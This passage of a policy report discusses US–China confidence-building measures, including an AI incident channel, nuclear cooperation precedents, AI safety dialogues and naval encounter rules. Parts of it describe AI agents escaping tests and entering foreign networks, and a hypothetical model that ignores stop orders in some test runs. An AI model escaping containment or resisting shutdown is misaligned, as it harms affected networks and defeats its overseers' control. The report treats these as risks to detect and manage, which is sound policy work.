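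Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Elmgren and Koh would limit it to technical facts about the incident, excluding attribution and intelligence exchange. This limit suits the first notice, but the two sides cannot avoid attribution for long, because the receiving government most wants to know whether the other state ordered the intrusion. The sender could say in the update whether it did, without having to prove it.

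The two governments also need to agree on what each will do after a warning. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that they lack a common understanding of how to respond, so they could mistake a technical event for an attack. At a minimum, the sender could promise to stop the system and preserve its logs. The receiver could promise not to retaliate before the 24-hour update unless the intrusion continues or people are in danger, and would remain free to disconnect its own machines at any time.

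Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident involves nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. A six-hour deadline would be far too slow for such an incident. The duty officer should send whatever is known within minutes, over both the AI channel and the military crisis line.

The country sending a warning may not know that a network has a nuclear role, and the country receiving it may not want to reveal that role. Either side should therefore be able to mark a warning for the other's leader without explaining why. The same mark would be used for warnings about power grids and other critical systems, so it would not confirm that the network carried nuclear orders.

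### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

The closest precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and both the United States and China are parties.

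Under the convention, a state must immediately notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any country that a nuclear accident may physically affect. It must give the accident's nature, time and exact location, then supply details such as the likely cause and the weather conditions as they become available. Each state must also name a contact point that is always available.

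The convention sets a rather vague threshold for notification. States must give notice when radioactive material has crossed a border or may cross one, and the release could matter for another state's radiological safety. The convention doesn't specify how much radiation that means. Washington and Beijing could also start with a general threshold and a few clear examples, then refine it as cases arise. The convention leaves notice of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, which shows that governments can agree on civilian accidents first.

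The precedent is less helpful on why a government would send a notice at all. Radioactive fallout is hard to hide from neighbours with detectors, so Moscow kept Chernobyl secret for only two days, but an intrusion by an AI agent can go unnoticed for months. It may also be unclear which government should send the notice, because an AI model isn't tied to one place as a reactor is. An American customer might run a Chinese model on servers in Singapore, for example. A simple rule for such cases would be that whichever government learns of the incident first sends the notice, since a duplicate would do no harm.

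### When staying silent looks cheaper

Suppose an American company's AI agent enters a hospital network in China, and the US government learns of it before the hospital does. All numbers in this example are invented. If the Chinese government blames the US government and retaliates, the harm to the United States is 100 units.

If Washington stays silent, there is a 50 percent chance that China discovers the intrusion and, if it does, a 40 percent chance that it blames the US government. If blame does 100 units of harm, the expected harm of silence is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. Sending a notice reduces the chance of blame to 10 percent but adds 5 units of harm from embarrassment and disclosed information. The total is then 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15, so Washington does better to send the notice.

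If the chance of discovery is only 20 percent, the expected loss from silence is 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8, and Washington does better by keeping quiet. The two choices have equal expected losses when the chance is 37.5 percent. The table shows how other changes affect the decision.

| Situation | Cost of silence | Cost of a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery is 50% likely | 20 | 15 |
| Discovery is 20% likely | 8 | 15 |
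| Discovery is 20% likely, and a hidden intrusion is blamed on the state 80% of the time | 16 | 15 |
| Discovery is 50% likely, but disclosure costs 15 instead of 5 | 20 | 25 |

The third row shows how an agreement could change the result. Once both governments have promised to report such events, an intrusion that one government hid looks much more suspicious. Domestic reporting laws would also help, because more people would know about each incident and one of them might reveal it.

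The calculation so far leaves out the benefit of a warning to the hospital. Suppose an early warning is worth 12 to China because the hospital can disconnect its machines before patients suffer. When discovery is unlikely, sending a notice leaves Washington 7 worse off than staying silent. If each country had one such accident and sent a notice, each would lose 7 from its own notice and gain 12 from the other's. Both therefore benefit from a rule of always giving notice, even though each would be tempted to break it when the accident was its own.

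This is a reason to want something firmer than the voluntary channel that Elmgren and Koh propose. They argue that a channel with no enforceable commitments is easy to set up and gives neither side an advantage. It would also be easier to reconcile with Kratsios's objections to global governance. A political promise to report a short list of incidents would be firmer without being legally binding, because breaking it would be embarrassing.

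### Three objections to the channel

A government could attack a network and then report the attack as an accident. But if it sent the notice before the victim detected anything, it would reveal where the intruder was and admit which country it came from, and the victim could shut the intruder out. A notice sent after discovery deserves much less trust. Repeated excuses would also become less believable. If, say, one accidental intrusion in ten hit a defence network (a made-up figure), three in a row would do so by chance only once in a thousand. The danger is greatest with a single, carefully chosen attack, so a notice should never require the receiver to leave a suspicious system running.

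Companies and security officials may worry more about exposing weaknesses. An account of how an agent escaped would help anyone who wanted to make another agent escape. American officials have a particular reason for caution, because China has required companies since 2021 to report newly discovered software flaws to the government within two days, and Western researchers believe its intelligence services see the reports. In the fourth row of the table, where the harm from disclosure is set at 15, Washington keeps quiet even when discovery is fairly likely. Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A notice can usually describe the signs of an intrusion without explaining how the agent got out of its test. But if the victim must learn about a flaw in its own software to remove the agent, the sender will have to disclose the flaw or let the damage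 continue.

Either government could also use the channel to gather intelligence. It might ask about an invented incident to learn which networks the other side monitors, or judge how important a network is by how quickly the other side replies. The two offices can limit this by using a fixed form and sending routine replies after the same interval, such as two hours, whatever they have found. They should not have to confirm damage or identify a network's users. Real incidents would still reveal something about each side's defences. A government could refuse to answer a question it considered too sensitive, but the other side might then assume the worst.

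## Using talks on shared threats to support the measures

An AI incident channel will be of little use if the officials at each end have never met and disagree about what counts as an incident. Talks on shared threats may help with both problems. Shared threats are dangers that neither government wants, such as a terrorist with a nuclear bomb, an AI-aided biological attack or an AI system that escapes human control. Officials can discuss them without first deciding who must limit which weapons.

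Such talks could support the other measures by creating shared terms, showing each side what the other fears, building contacts to use in a crisis, and producing tasks small enough to finish. American and Chinese nuclear scientists have worked together on and off since the 1970s, and their record supports some of these hopes much better than others.

### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

In July 1994 the State Department asked for scientific exchanges between the three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's China projects, describes the programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The exchanges were formally unofficial, but an interagency group chaired by the State Department supervised the American side. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering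 Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Both sides contributed equipment and work, and no American money went to China.

The largest project was a July 1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to guard nuclear material and keep exact accounts of it. China supplied a vault-type room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, while the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. This was a good subject for rivals to work on together because better security at Chinese vaults protects Americans from nuclear theft without helping China fight the United States.

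The exchanges also gave Americans access they could not get elsewhere. At a workshop in August 1997, Americans explained how US weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to attend. The US embassy called the workshop its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. China's cabinet issued new export rules the same week, so the workshop cannot have prompted them, but it reached some of the experts who could help apply them.

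In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the ground tremors that mining causes, which would help analysts recognise nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared that the data would reveal how powerful those tests had been. It had reason to worry, because according to Yanliang Pan's 2026 history of nuclear diplomacy in *The Foreign Service Journal*, a Chinese physicist had arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons sites, and what they learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

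The programme ended in a spying scandal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China: Suspected Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapon Secrets*, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported on 25 May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on seven US warheads. The committee also argued that laboratory visits let Chinese scientists meet American weapons designers outside the official sessions and identify those who might give away secrets.

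Di Capua (1999), writing from Livermore in *The Cox Report and the US–China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that the laboratories had recognised this risk at the start and controlled the contacts throughout. Di Capua added that the programme stopped just as it was beginning to benefit American security. Wolfgang Panofsky objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not tried to weigh what the United States lost from scientific contacts against what it gained. He was right about that omission, but the committee's concern was also reasonable, because controls on an official agenda can't prevent informal conversations, such as those over dinner.

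The contacts ended before anyone could try them in a crisis. They had been over for about two years when the EP-3 collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, and they had still not resumed in 2014. The security scholar Lora Saalman said in Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) that some American officials wanted to restart them, but the Chinese side had long been reluctant and had previously demanded an apology for the Cox allegations.

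### A training centre and two African reactors

Cooperation recovered first in civilian nuclear security. At a summit in Washington in April 2010, the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, proposed a centre where guards, inspectors and technicians could learn to protect nuclear material. It opened in Beijing in March 2016. China manages the centre and the United States provides equipment for analysis, tests and training, according to China Daily (2016). Sandia LabNews lists Los Alamos, which was at the heart of the 1999 scandal, among the laboratories that worked on the centre.

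Xinhua (2016) reported that the centre could train about 2,000 people a year from China and its neighbours, and called it the largest nuclear programme funded directly by both governments. That figure is the centre's capacity and doesn't measure how many guards took a course or whether they became better at stopping thieves. The centre also left out military nuclear security, the subject closest to the Cox dispute. Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* that the two countries had made remarkable progress in every area except the military one, which arguably mattered most.

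The reactor project produced a result that inspectors could measure. China had sold small research reactors to Ghana, Nigeria, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. Each ran on about a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to roughly 90 percent. A kilogram is far too little for a warhead, as the Arms Control Association's *Nigeria Ships HEU to China* notes, but a thief could combine it with material from elsewhere. Many research reactors are on university campuses with light security.

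In 2009 American and Chinese experts agreed to convert the reactors to a fuel that is not directly usable in a bomb. According to Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress's *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, the United States paid $1.7 million and built a facility in China for testing new reactor cores, while China paid to convert the reactors it had supplied. The same amount of less enriched uranium would have produced fewer neutrons for experiments, so the engineers cut the enrichment to about 13 percent and used almost ten times as much uranium. The new core therefore contained more uranium-235 than the old one.

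After a trial in China in 2016, the partners converted Ghana's reactor in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018 and flew the old fuel to China. NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and material, said each shipment removed the last known highly enriched uranium from the country (NNSA 2017; NNSA 2018). In June 2020 the reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria, where conversion was always going to be politically difficult, still used the old fuel.

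None of this improved wider relations. In 2018, while the teams were working in Nigeria, Washington sharply restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing theft of technology and possible military use. The trade war began the same year. The project continued anyway, and it didn't depend on either president wanting to look friendly. Technical agencies ran it, the two governments had settled early who would pay for what, and the International Atomic Energy Agency and the host countries also had a stake in finishing it.

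Even successful cooperation can give a rival a new tool. Pan recalls that American diplomats pressed China in the 1990s to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and that American experts helped design the system. China now uses that system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths, metals that American industry needs.

### Geneva, and the change of mood in 2026

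American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised them in California. A large American delegation wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed the subject as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls.

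Washington was denying the Chinese the chips they needed to build the most powerful models while warning them how dangerous such models might be, and they found it hard to separate the two subjects. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap. The meeting did not produce a shared view of the danger, but it showed the Americans what the Chinese feared, much as the refusal to share data on mining tremors had in 1996.

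The participants disagree about how sincere the Chinese answer was. Sullivan believes that Chinese leaders are less convinced than Americans that AI will soon match people at most intellectual work, so loss of control seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts this because Chinese engineers follow American laboratories closely. New evidence could change Beijing's mind if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is, Chinese officials already understood the danger and were bargaining.

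In spring 2026, Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. The Los Angeles Times reported alarm in both Washington and Beijing, and Remler said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The Trump administration, which had shown little interest in the Geneva talks, now wanted a channel with Beijing to discuss AI.

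The subject had also changed. During the May summit, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. It is much easier for the two governments to agree on the danger of hackers who can empty bank accounts in either country than on the danger of an AI that may one day disobey everyone. Agreeing about hackers also doesn't require either government to admit that its own companies are the problem.

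China's willingness to set up a channel is better evidence that its position has changed since the Geneva meeting than Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI. Xi's words, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, are almost the same as those in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, seven months before Geneva.

### Shared terms and contacts from unofficial dialogues

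Experts discussed these subjects before their governments did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and in 2024 its participants published a preliminary glossary of AI terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval.

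Top Chinese scientists had endorsed the concern about runaway AI two months before Chinese diplomats dismissed it in Geneva. Agreement among scientists evidently does not carry over to negotiators by itself. Shared terms have also had limited effect so far. The two governments still call their talks by different names and have not said what counts as an incident.

These meetings have done more to build contacts. In February 2025 China created the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the government institutes that test AI in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names Yao among the association's key figures. Another is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has led the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. American experts who spent years meeting with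 them now know some of the people who speak for China abroad on AI safety.

No published case shows such a contact helping in an emergency. Ambassador Prueher knew senior Chinese officers well in 2001 and still waited twelve hours for a meeting. An acquaintance probably can't make a government answer before it wants to. But she might clarify a confusing reply once it comes, or tell her own officials that a strange American explanation about a test gone wrong is technically plausible.

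In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found that the new association seemed designed to represent China and advise its government, and did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself. An American tester who wants to compare methods would therefore need to meet engineers from the association's member institutes and from companies.

### What the two sides can safely exchange

Bessent set out a plan for such an exchange on 10 November 2026, in a New York dinner speech reported by The Straits Times. He expected the two governments to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, and warned against illusions about their differences. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"事宜* (2026) reported the testing plan to Chinese readers, alongside remarks by China's ambassador, Xie Feng, who called at the same dinner for more cooperation in science and technology.

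An exchange of practices would not require any company to test. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin two weeks later, wanted the governments to go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That is a sensible topic for later, but the talks would then have to cover regulation, on which Washington resists foreign influence.

The idea of sharing tests is older than the official talks. In 2023 OpenAI and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the resulting measures. The table shows their status as of early December 2026.

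| Measure proposed in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines and incident sharing | The two governments agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026 but have published no rules for it |
| Model and system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and tests | Leading American companies publish them; there is no US–China standard |
| Labels and watermarks that show where content came from | China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025; many American companies add them voluntarily |
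| Joint red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses | American and British government institutes have tested models together; no official US–China test is publicly known |
| Table-top exercises | No official US–China exercise on AI is publicly known |
| Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Bessent announced a plan to exchange testing practices in November 2026 |

Companies and governments acting separately have made most of the progress. The measures that require Americans and Chinese to work together in person have hardly begun.

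Shoker and colleagues argued that rivals can cooperate on safety because research on making models safe is separate from research on making them perform better. Explaining nuclear physics is a capability, for example, while refusing to give bomb-building instructions is a safeguard. The division is useful, but some research falls on both sides. AI safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots far more useful and profitable. Officials therefore have to sort the material item by item.

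| Danger | Reasonable to share | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided biological attack | How to compare novices who use a model with novices who do not; how to score the results | The test questions, laboratory instructions and any prompts that got dangerous answers |
| Loss of control | The length, tools and scoring rules of a test; the general causes of past failures | A working method of escape that developers have not yet blocked |
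| AI-aided hacking | Categories of severity; how quickly organisations repaired known flaws | Flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Any of these | Whether and when a developer tested a model before release | Model weights and training methods |

Comparing test methods can be very useful even when neither side reveals anything about its own models. In a hypothetical example, an American team and a Chinese team download the same public model and test how often it ignores an order to stop. The Americans see this in 30 of 200 runs, or 15 percent, and the Chinese in 6 of 200, or 3 percent. If both governments set the limit at 5 percent, the American government would call the model unsafe and the Chinese government would approve it.

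The teams then discover that the Americans let the model take 50 steps in each run and the Chinese only 10. If every 10 steps carry a 3 percent risk of a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in 50 steps is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. The two results therefore agree almost perfectly once the length of the test is taken into account. Without the comparison, each team might have suspected the other of carelessness or lying. They could now settle on a test length, and they would understand each other's reports when a real incident occurred.

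### An agenda for the AI Dialogue

The people who will staff the incident channel should attend from the first technical meeting, so that they already know their counterparts if an incident happens in the middle of the night. Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and engineers from the Chinese association's member institutes should join them. Companies could send experts to particular sessions, under a rule that nobody discusses unreleased models. The foreign ministries could approve the agenda and read the results without attending every session, as officials did for the laboratory exchanges. Each side should assume that the other's intelligence service will also read the results.

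Keeping the talks apart from trade and chips will be harder. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent, The Straits Times reported. Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who leads the AI safety talks for the United States, therefore also helps decide which chips China may have.

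Washington could reduce this problem by naming someone outside the Treasury to run the technical group. The two sides could also agree in writing to discuss chips only in the trade consultations, and not to offer or withhold safety information as leverage there. Beijing might not accept this, since the talks are one of the few places where it can press its complaint about chips. It would have more reason to agree if the group's work placed no limits on Chinese AI. If a meeting went ahead in the same month as a new chip rule, that would show the agreement was working.

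The first tasks should be ones that a small team can finish in a few months:

1. Each side separately sorts the same 20 invented incidents into those that require a warning and those that do not. The teams then discuss the cases on which they differ. This would give the channel a working definition faster than an argument over wording.
2. Both sides run one test on the same publicly available model, as in the example above, and publish a short joint note on why their results differed.
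3. The channel's staff rehearse an incident from first notice to closing report.

The talks could turn next to biological risk. Companies in both countries make DNA to order, and careful ones check whether an order contains part of a dangerous pathogen's genome. Each government could send disguised but harmless orders to its own companies and tell the other government what share the companies caught, without revealing how it disguised the orders. The obvious nuclear task is to convert any Chinese-built reactors that still use weapons-grade fuel.

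He (2025), in *US–China Reassurance*, recommends that rivals follow words with actions, reciprocate each other's steps, and build norms gradually. He also warns that a rival may take reassurance for weakness and that audiences at home may call it appeasement. Technical work is less likely to draw such criticism at home, because something as dull as a note on test length is hard to turn into a scandal.

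### What the sceptics say

American opponents think such talks would mostly benefit China. When Hui Zhang proposed new laboratory exchanges in 2014, Michael Auslin of the American Enterprise Institute told Nextgov that they would probably become a "Trojan Horse" through which China learned how Americans protect their nuclear sites. Saalman was more sympathetic but also thought the proposals seemed to favour China. The side with less experience usually learns more from an exchange of methods, and in AI testing that may well be China.

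Remler adds that in past talks on trade and hacking, China presented itself as the weaker party, won easier terms and later left Washington feeling that American companies had lost out. Accusations of theft strengthen the case for scepticism. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told Congress that Chinese developers "distill" American models, training their own systems on the models' answers, and called the term a polite word for stealing. A sceptic may ask why Americans should help the same companies test their products.

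One answer is that Americans bear some of the risk when a Chinese company tests its AI badly. An AI agent that escapes in Hangzhou can reach a hospital in Ohio within seconds. Remler's examples also involved promises that China could break or exploit later, whereas comparing test methods requires neither side to trust a promise. But this answer applies only to the items in the left-hand column of the sharing table. If a method mainly helps developers make models more capable, or would show attackers how to get past American safeguards, the sceptics are right and Washington should keep it to itself.

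Chinese sceptics can quote Bessent himself. He said in May that Washington could have wholesome discussions with Beijing on AI "because we are in the lead", and that it would put American practices and values into the rules and then take them to the world (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). To an official in Beijing, that sounds like the United States writing rules to keep its lead, and the new chip limits seem to confirm it. He might add that American companies are the ones racing to build systems that could escape control, so they should bear the cost of making them safe. He may also recall that intelligence staff accompanied American scientists when they toured China's nuclear weapons sites.

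China has less reason to avoid the small tasks than to avoid American rules. American AI agents have already entered other organisations' networks by accident, and China's hospitals and ministries would be exposed to the next such incident whether or not its officials attended the talks. At the talks, Chinese officials could learn how American companies test for these escapes and ask why the tests missed the last one. They could also insist that Chinese institutes supply half of the 20 sample incidents and half of the tests, so that the common terms are not simply American ones. If Washington refused, sceptics in Beijing would have good evidence for their view.

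## Judging whether the measures work

Governments tend to count a signed text or a completed meeting as a success. An outsider who wants to know whether a measure makes a dangerous surprise less likely can ask four harder questions:

1. Do the two sides use it?
2. Do they use it in time, before the decision that it is supposed to inform?
3. Does either side behave differently as a result?
4. Does it keep working when relations break down?

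These tests work best on the rules for encounters between warships and military aircraft, because those rules have the longest record. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules in 1972, and the United States and China began developing theirs in 1998.

### The 1972 agreement

American and Soviet crews harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber making passes near the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the sea, and the bomber's whole crew died.

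The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. According to a summary by FAS, it bans mock attacks, shining lights onto the bridges of the other side's ships and dropping dangerous objects near ships. Complaints go through the naval attachés in each capital, and the two navies meet every year to review them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* explains that Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances, but Washington refused, so the agreement leaves much to a captain's judgement.

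The American and Soviet navies used their Incidents at Sea agreement. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai 2003) describes how an attaché received each complaint well before the annual meeting, so the accused side had time to investigate. The first severe test came in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) reports that no serious incident occurred between them and partly credits the U.S.-Soviet agreement.

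The usual evidence that behaviour changed is a fall in the number of incidents each year. Chai, a Taiwanese naval officer, reports more than 100 "serious" incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 "potentially dangerous" ones between June 1982 and June 1983, a figure that came from the US Navy secretary, John Lehman. Pedrozo gives the same two numbers but dates the fall to two years after the agreement took effect, which would be 1974. Neither account defines its categories. If "potentially dangerous" covers more incidents than "serious", then serious incidents fell by more than 60 percent.

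Another count is hard to reconcile with either version. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book by the naval historian David Winkler, notes that the book lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving Soviet, Russian or Chinese forces. The book ends in 2016, so the average is about seven a year. At 40 a year, the American and Soviet navies would have passed 300 by about 1980.

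The agreement's apparent effect also depends on the starting year. Incidents dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before any agreement, and rose again in 1970. An analyst who starts counting in 1970 will credit the agreement with a larger drop than one who starts in 1969. The figures also come from only one side. McKinney (2019), reviewing *Incidents at Sea*, points out that Winkler used virtually no Russian sources, so readers can't tell whether Soviet officers blamed the Americans just as often.

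The number of incidents probably did fall, since American officials and historians agree on the direction, but the 60 percent figure deserves little weight. Individual complaints are better evidence because, unlike annual totals, they can be linked to particular changes. Lehman said at a 1983 news conference that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped" (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The US Navy changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. At another meeting, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the man would be punished.

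The agreement covered only the high seas, so events in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea offer a rough comparison with places where its rules applied. In 1988 two American warships sailed through those waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed both. Elsewhere, the two navies were following their rules fairly well. The comparison is imperfect because Washington had chosen those waters to press a legal claim. At that summer's review, the senior American, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such operations were needlessly provocative, and he afterwards recommended backing off. In 1989 the two governments settled the dispute through an implicit trade in which Moscow acknowledged the right of passage and Washington stopped demonstrating it.

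### Surviving Afghanistan

In April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the agreement near the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May.

M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that the American delegation should attend the review as scheduled. Otherwise, the Soviets might claim that Washington had breached the agreement and that it had to be renegotiated. He also argued that a navy with a grievance had more reason to attend, because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule but showed its displeasure by refusing lavish outings outside the capital. Its hosts were somewhat hurt and kept pointing out that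 the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The meetings slipped once in those years, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the 1985 review from May to November after an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany. The record since the Cold War has been weaker, with breaks of several years between meetings, and meeting has not guaranteed good conduct. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports that the two sides reaffirmed the agreement in Naples that June, in a year when Washington had complained of several aggressive Russian approaches. The agreement thus survived the 2014 rupture over Ukraine, but the good conduct it was meant to protect held up less well.

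### The US–China rules

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 gave American and Chinese officers a similar yearly meeting but few rules. American negotiators avoided the words "incidents at sea" because the phrase sounded like the Cold War.

The agreement's first big test was the EP-3 collision of April 2001. Most military contacts stopped for more than a year, but Pedrozo records a special meeting under the agreement in Guam that September and another in Beijing in December. The two sides did use the forum, but not until five months after the collision.

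In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship, the USNS *Impeccable*, south of Hainan. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag its towed sonar cable and then stopped in front of the American ship. Pedrozo, who helped negotiate the 1998 agreement, uses the case to argue against copying the 1972 agreement. A navy-to-navy deal would not bind fishing boats and cargo ships, and between 2005 and 2009 most of the interference came from China's civilian maritime agencies. This also makes counts of naval incidents unreliable, because a shift in harassment from warships to trawlers would lower the total without making anyone safer.

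In November 2014 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. It repeated the 1972 language against aiming guns and radars at each other. The ministries added rules for encounters between aircraft in September 2015.

Dangerous intercepts increased six years after those rules took effect. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 coercive and risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade and at least five times the earlier annual rate. The Pentagon's 2025 report describes an apparent fall in 2024. But Zhang, writing in Beijing in December 2025, thought dangerous encounters were increasing and called the existing military measures "no longer responsive".

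Maritime meetings stopped in August 2022, resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reports that the officers went through "typical cases" of encounters in November 2025. Such reviews seem to have done the most good in the 1972 system.

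The latest meeting took place in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. Global Times reported that the two sides reviewed how they had carried out the rules of behaviour that year and agreed on topics for 2027. The American delegation included officers from the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific air forces and the Coast Guard, according to UDN, while China did not name its participants. The public accounts contain no count of encounters or example of a practice that either side has changed. The US–China rules therefore pass the first test, but they do poorly on timing and fail the test of surviving a rupture. It remains unclear whether they have changed behaviour.

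### Why the Soviet rules did better

One comparative study predicted much of this. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, set American encounters with the Soviet Union beside those with China and compared them on six factors:

- the perceived risk of escalation;
- how similar the two sides' surveillance operations were;
- the political context;
- relative military strength;
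- rivalry among the armed services and their relations with civilian leaders;
- the importance of commercial shipping.

They concluded that China and the United States already had enough rules at sea and that the problem was Chinese motives. By 1972 Moscow feared that a clash between large fleets could escalate. Soviet and American ships were also spying off each other's coasts, so both navies wanted protection. In 2012 Beijing saw little danger of escalation and had few surveillance ships of its own to protect. It used risky manoeuvres to discourage American patrols. A Chinese officer told Americans that his side cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security.

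The study compares only two relationships, so it cannot show which factor mattered most, and the Chinese navy has grown a great deal since. But it notes that American and Chinese ships behaved professionally towards each other on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden while they were clashing near China. Crews that can follow the rules in the Gulf of Aden but break them near China don't need more training. Admiral Paparo has said he believes Chinese crews received orders to be more aggressive. If he is right, how well the rules work will depend largely on whether Beijing wants its crews to follow them.

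### Why proof is hard

A crisis that a measure prevents leaves no record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two militaries would have a fatal collision once every ten years on average without rules, and that effective rules would halve the rate. The chance of 20 years without a collision is then 14 percent if the rules do nothing and 37 percent if they work. An observer who began with even odds that the rules worked would be only about 73 percent sure after 20 years without a collision.

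Governments also tend to sign such agreements when relations are already improving. Redden and Saunders list the thaw of the early 1970s among the causes of the 1972 agreement, and that thaw could have calmed the two navies even without the agreement. In *Beyond Competition*, the historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement changed the form of the two countries' confrontation but did not ease the tension between them. That description is fair, but a rivalry is less dangerous once ships stop ramming each other.

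The same difficulty affects the fall in intercepts in 2024, which may have come from the 2023 summit or from the resumed meetings. Monthly figures would help to separate the two. If the fall began in December 2023, before the meetings resumed, the meetings cannot have started it.

Even with better figures, the two governments would disagree about what to count. Washington counts dangerous intercepts, while Beijing objects to the patrols themselves. Suppose the United States flies 1,000 patrols one year and records 90 dangerous intercepts, then flies 1,300 the next year and records 45. American officials could say that the danger had halved, Chinese officials could say that provocations had risen by 30 percent, and both calculations would be correct. The rate of dangerous intercepts per patrol, which fell from 9 percent to about 3.5 percent, would be more informative than either figure, but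 calculating it requires numbers from both sides.

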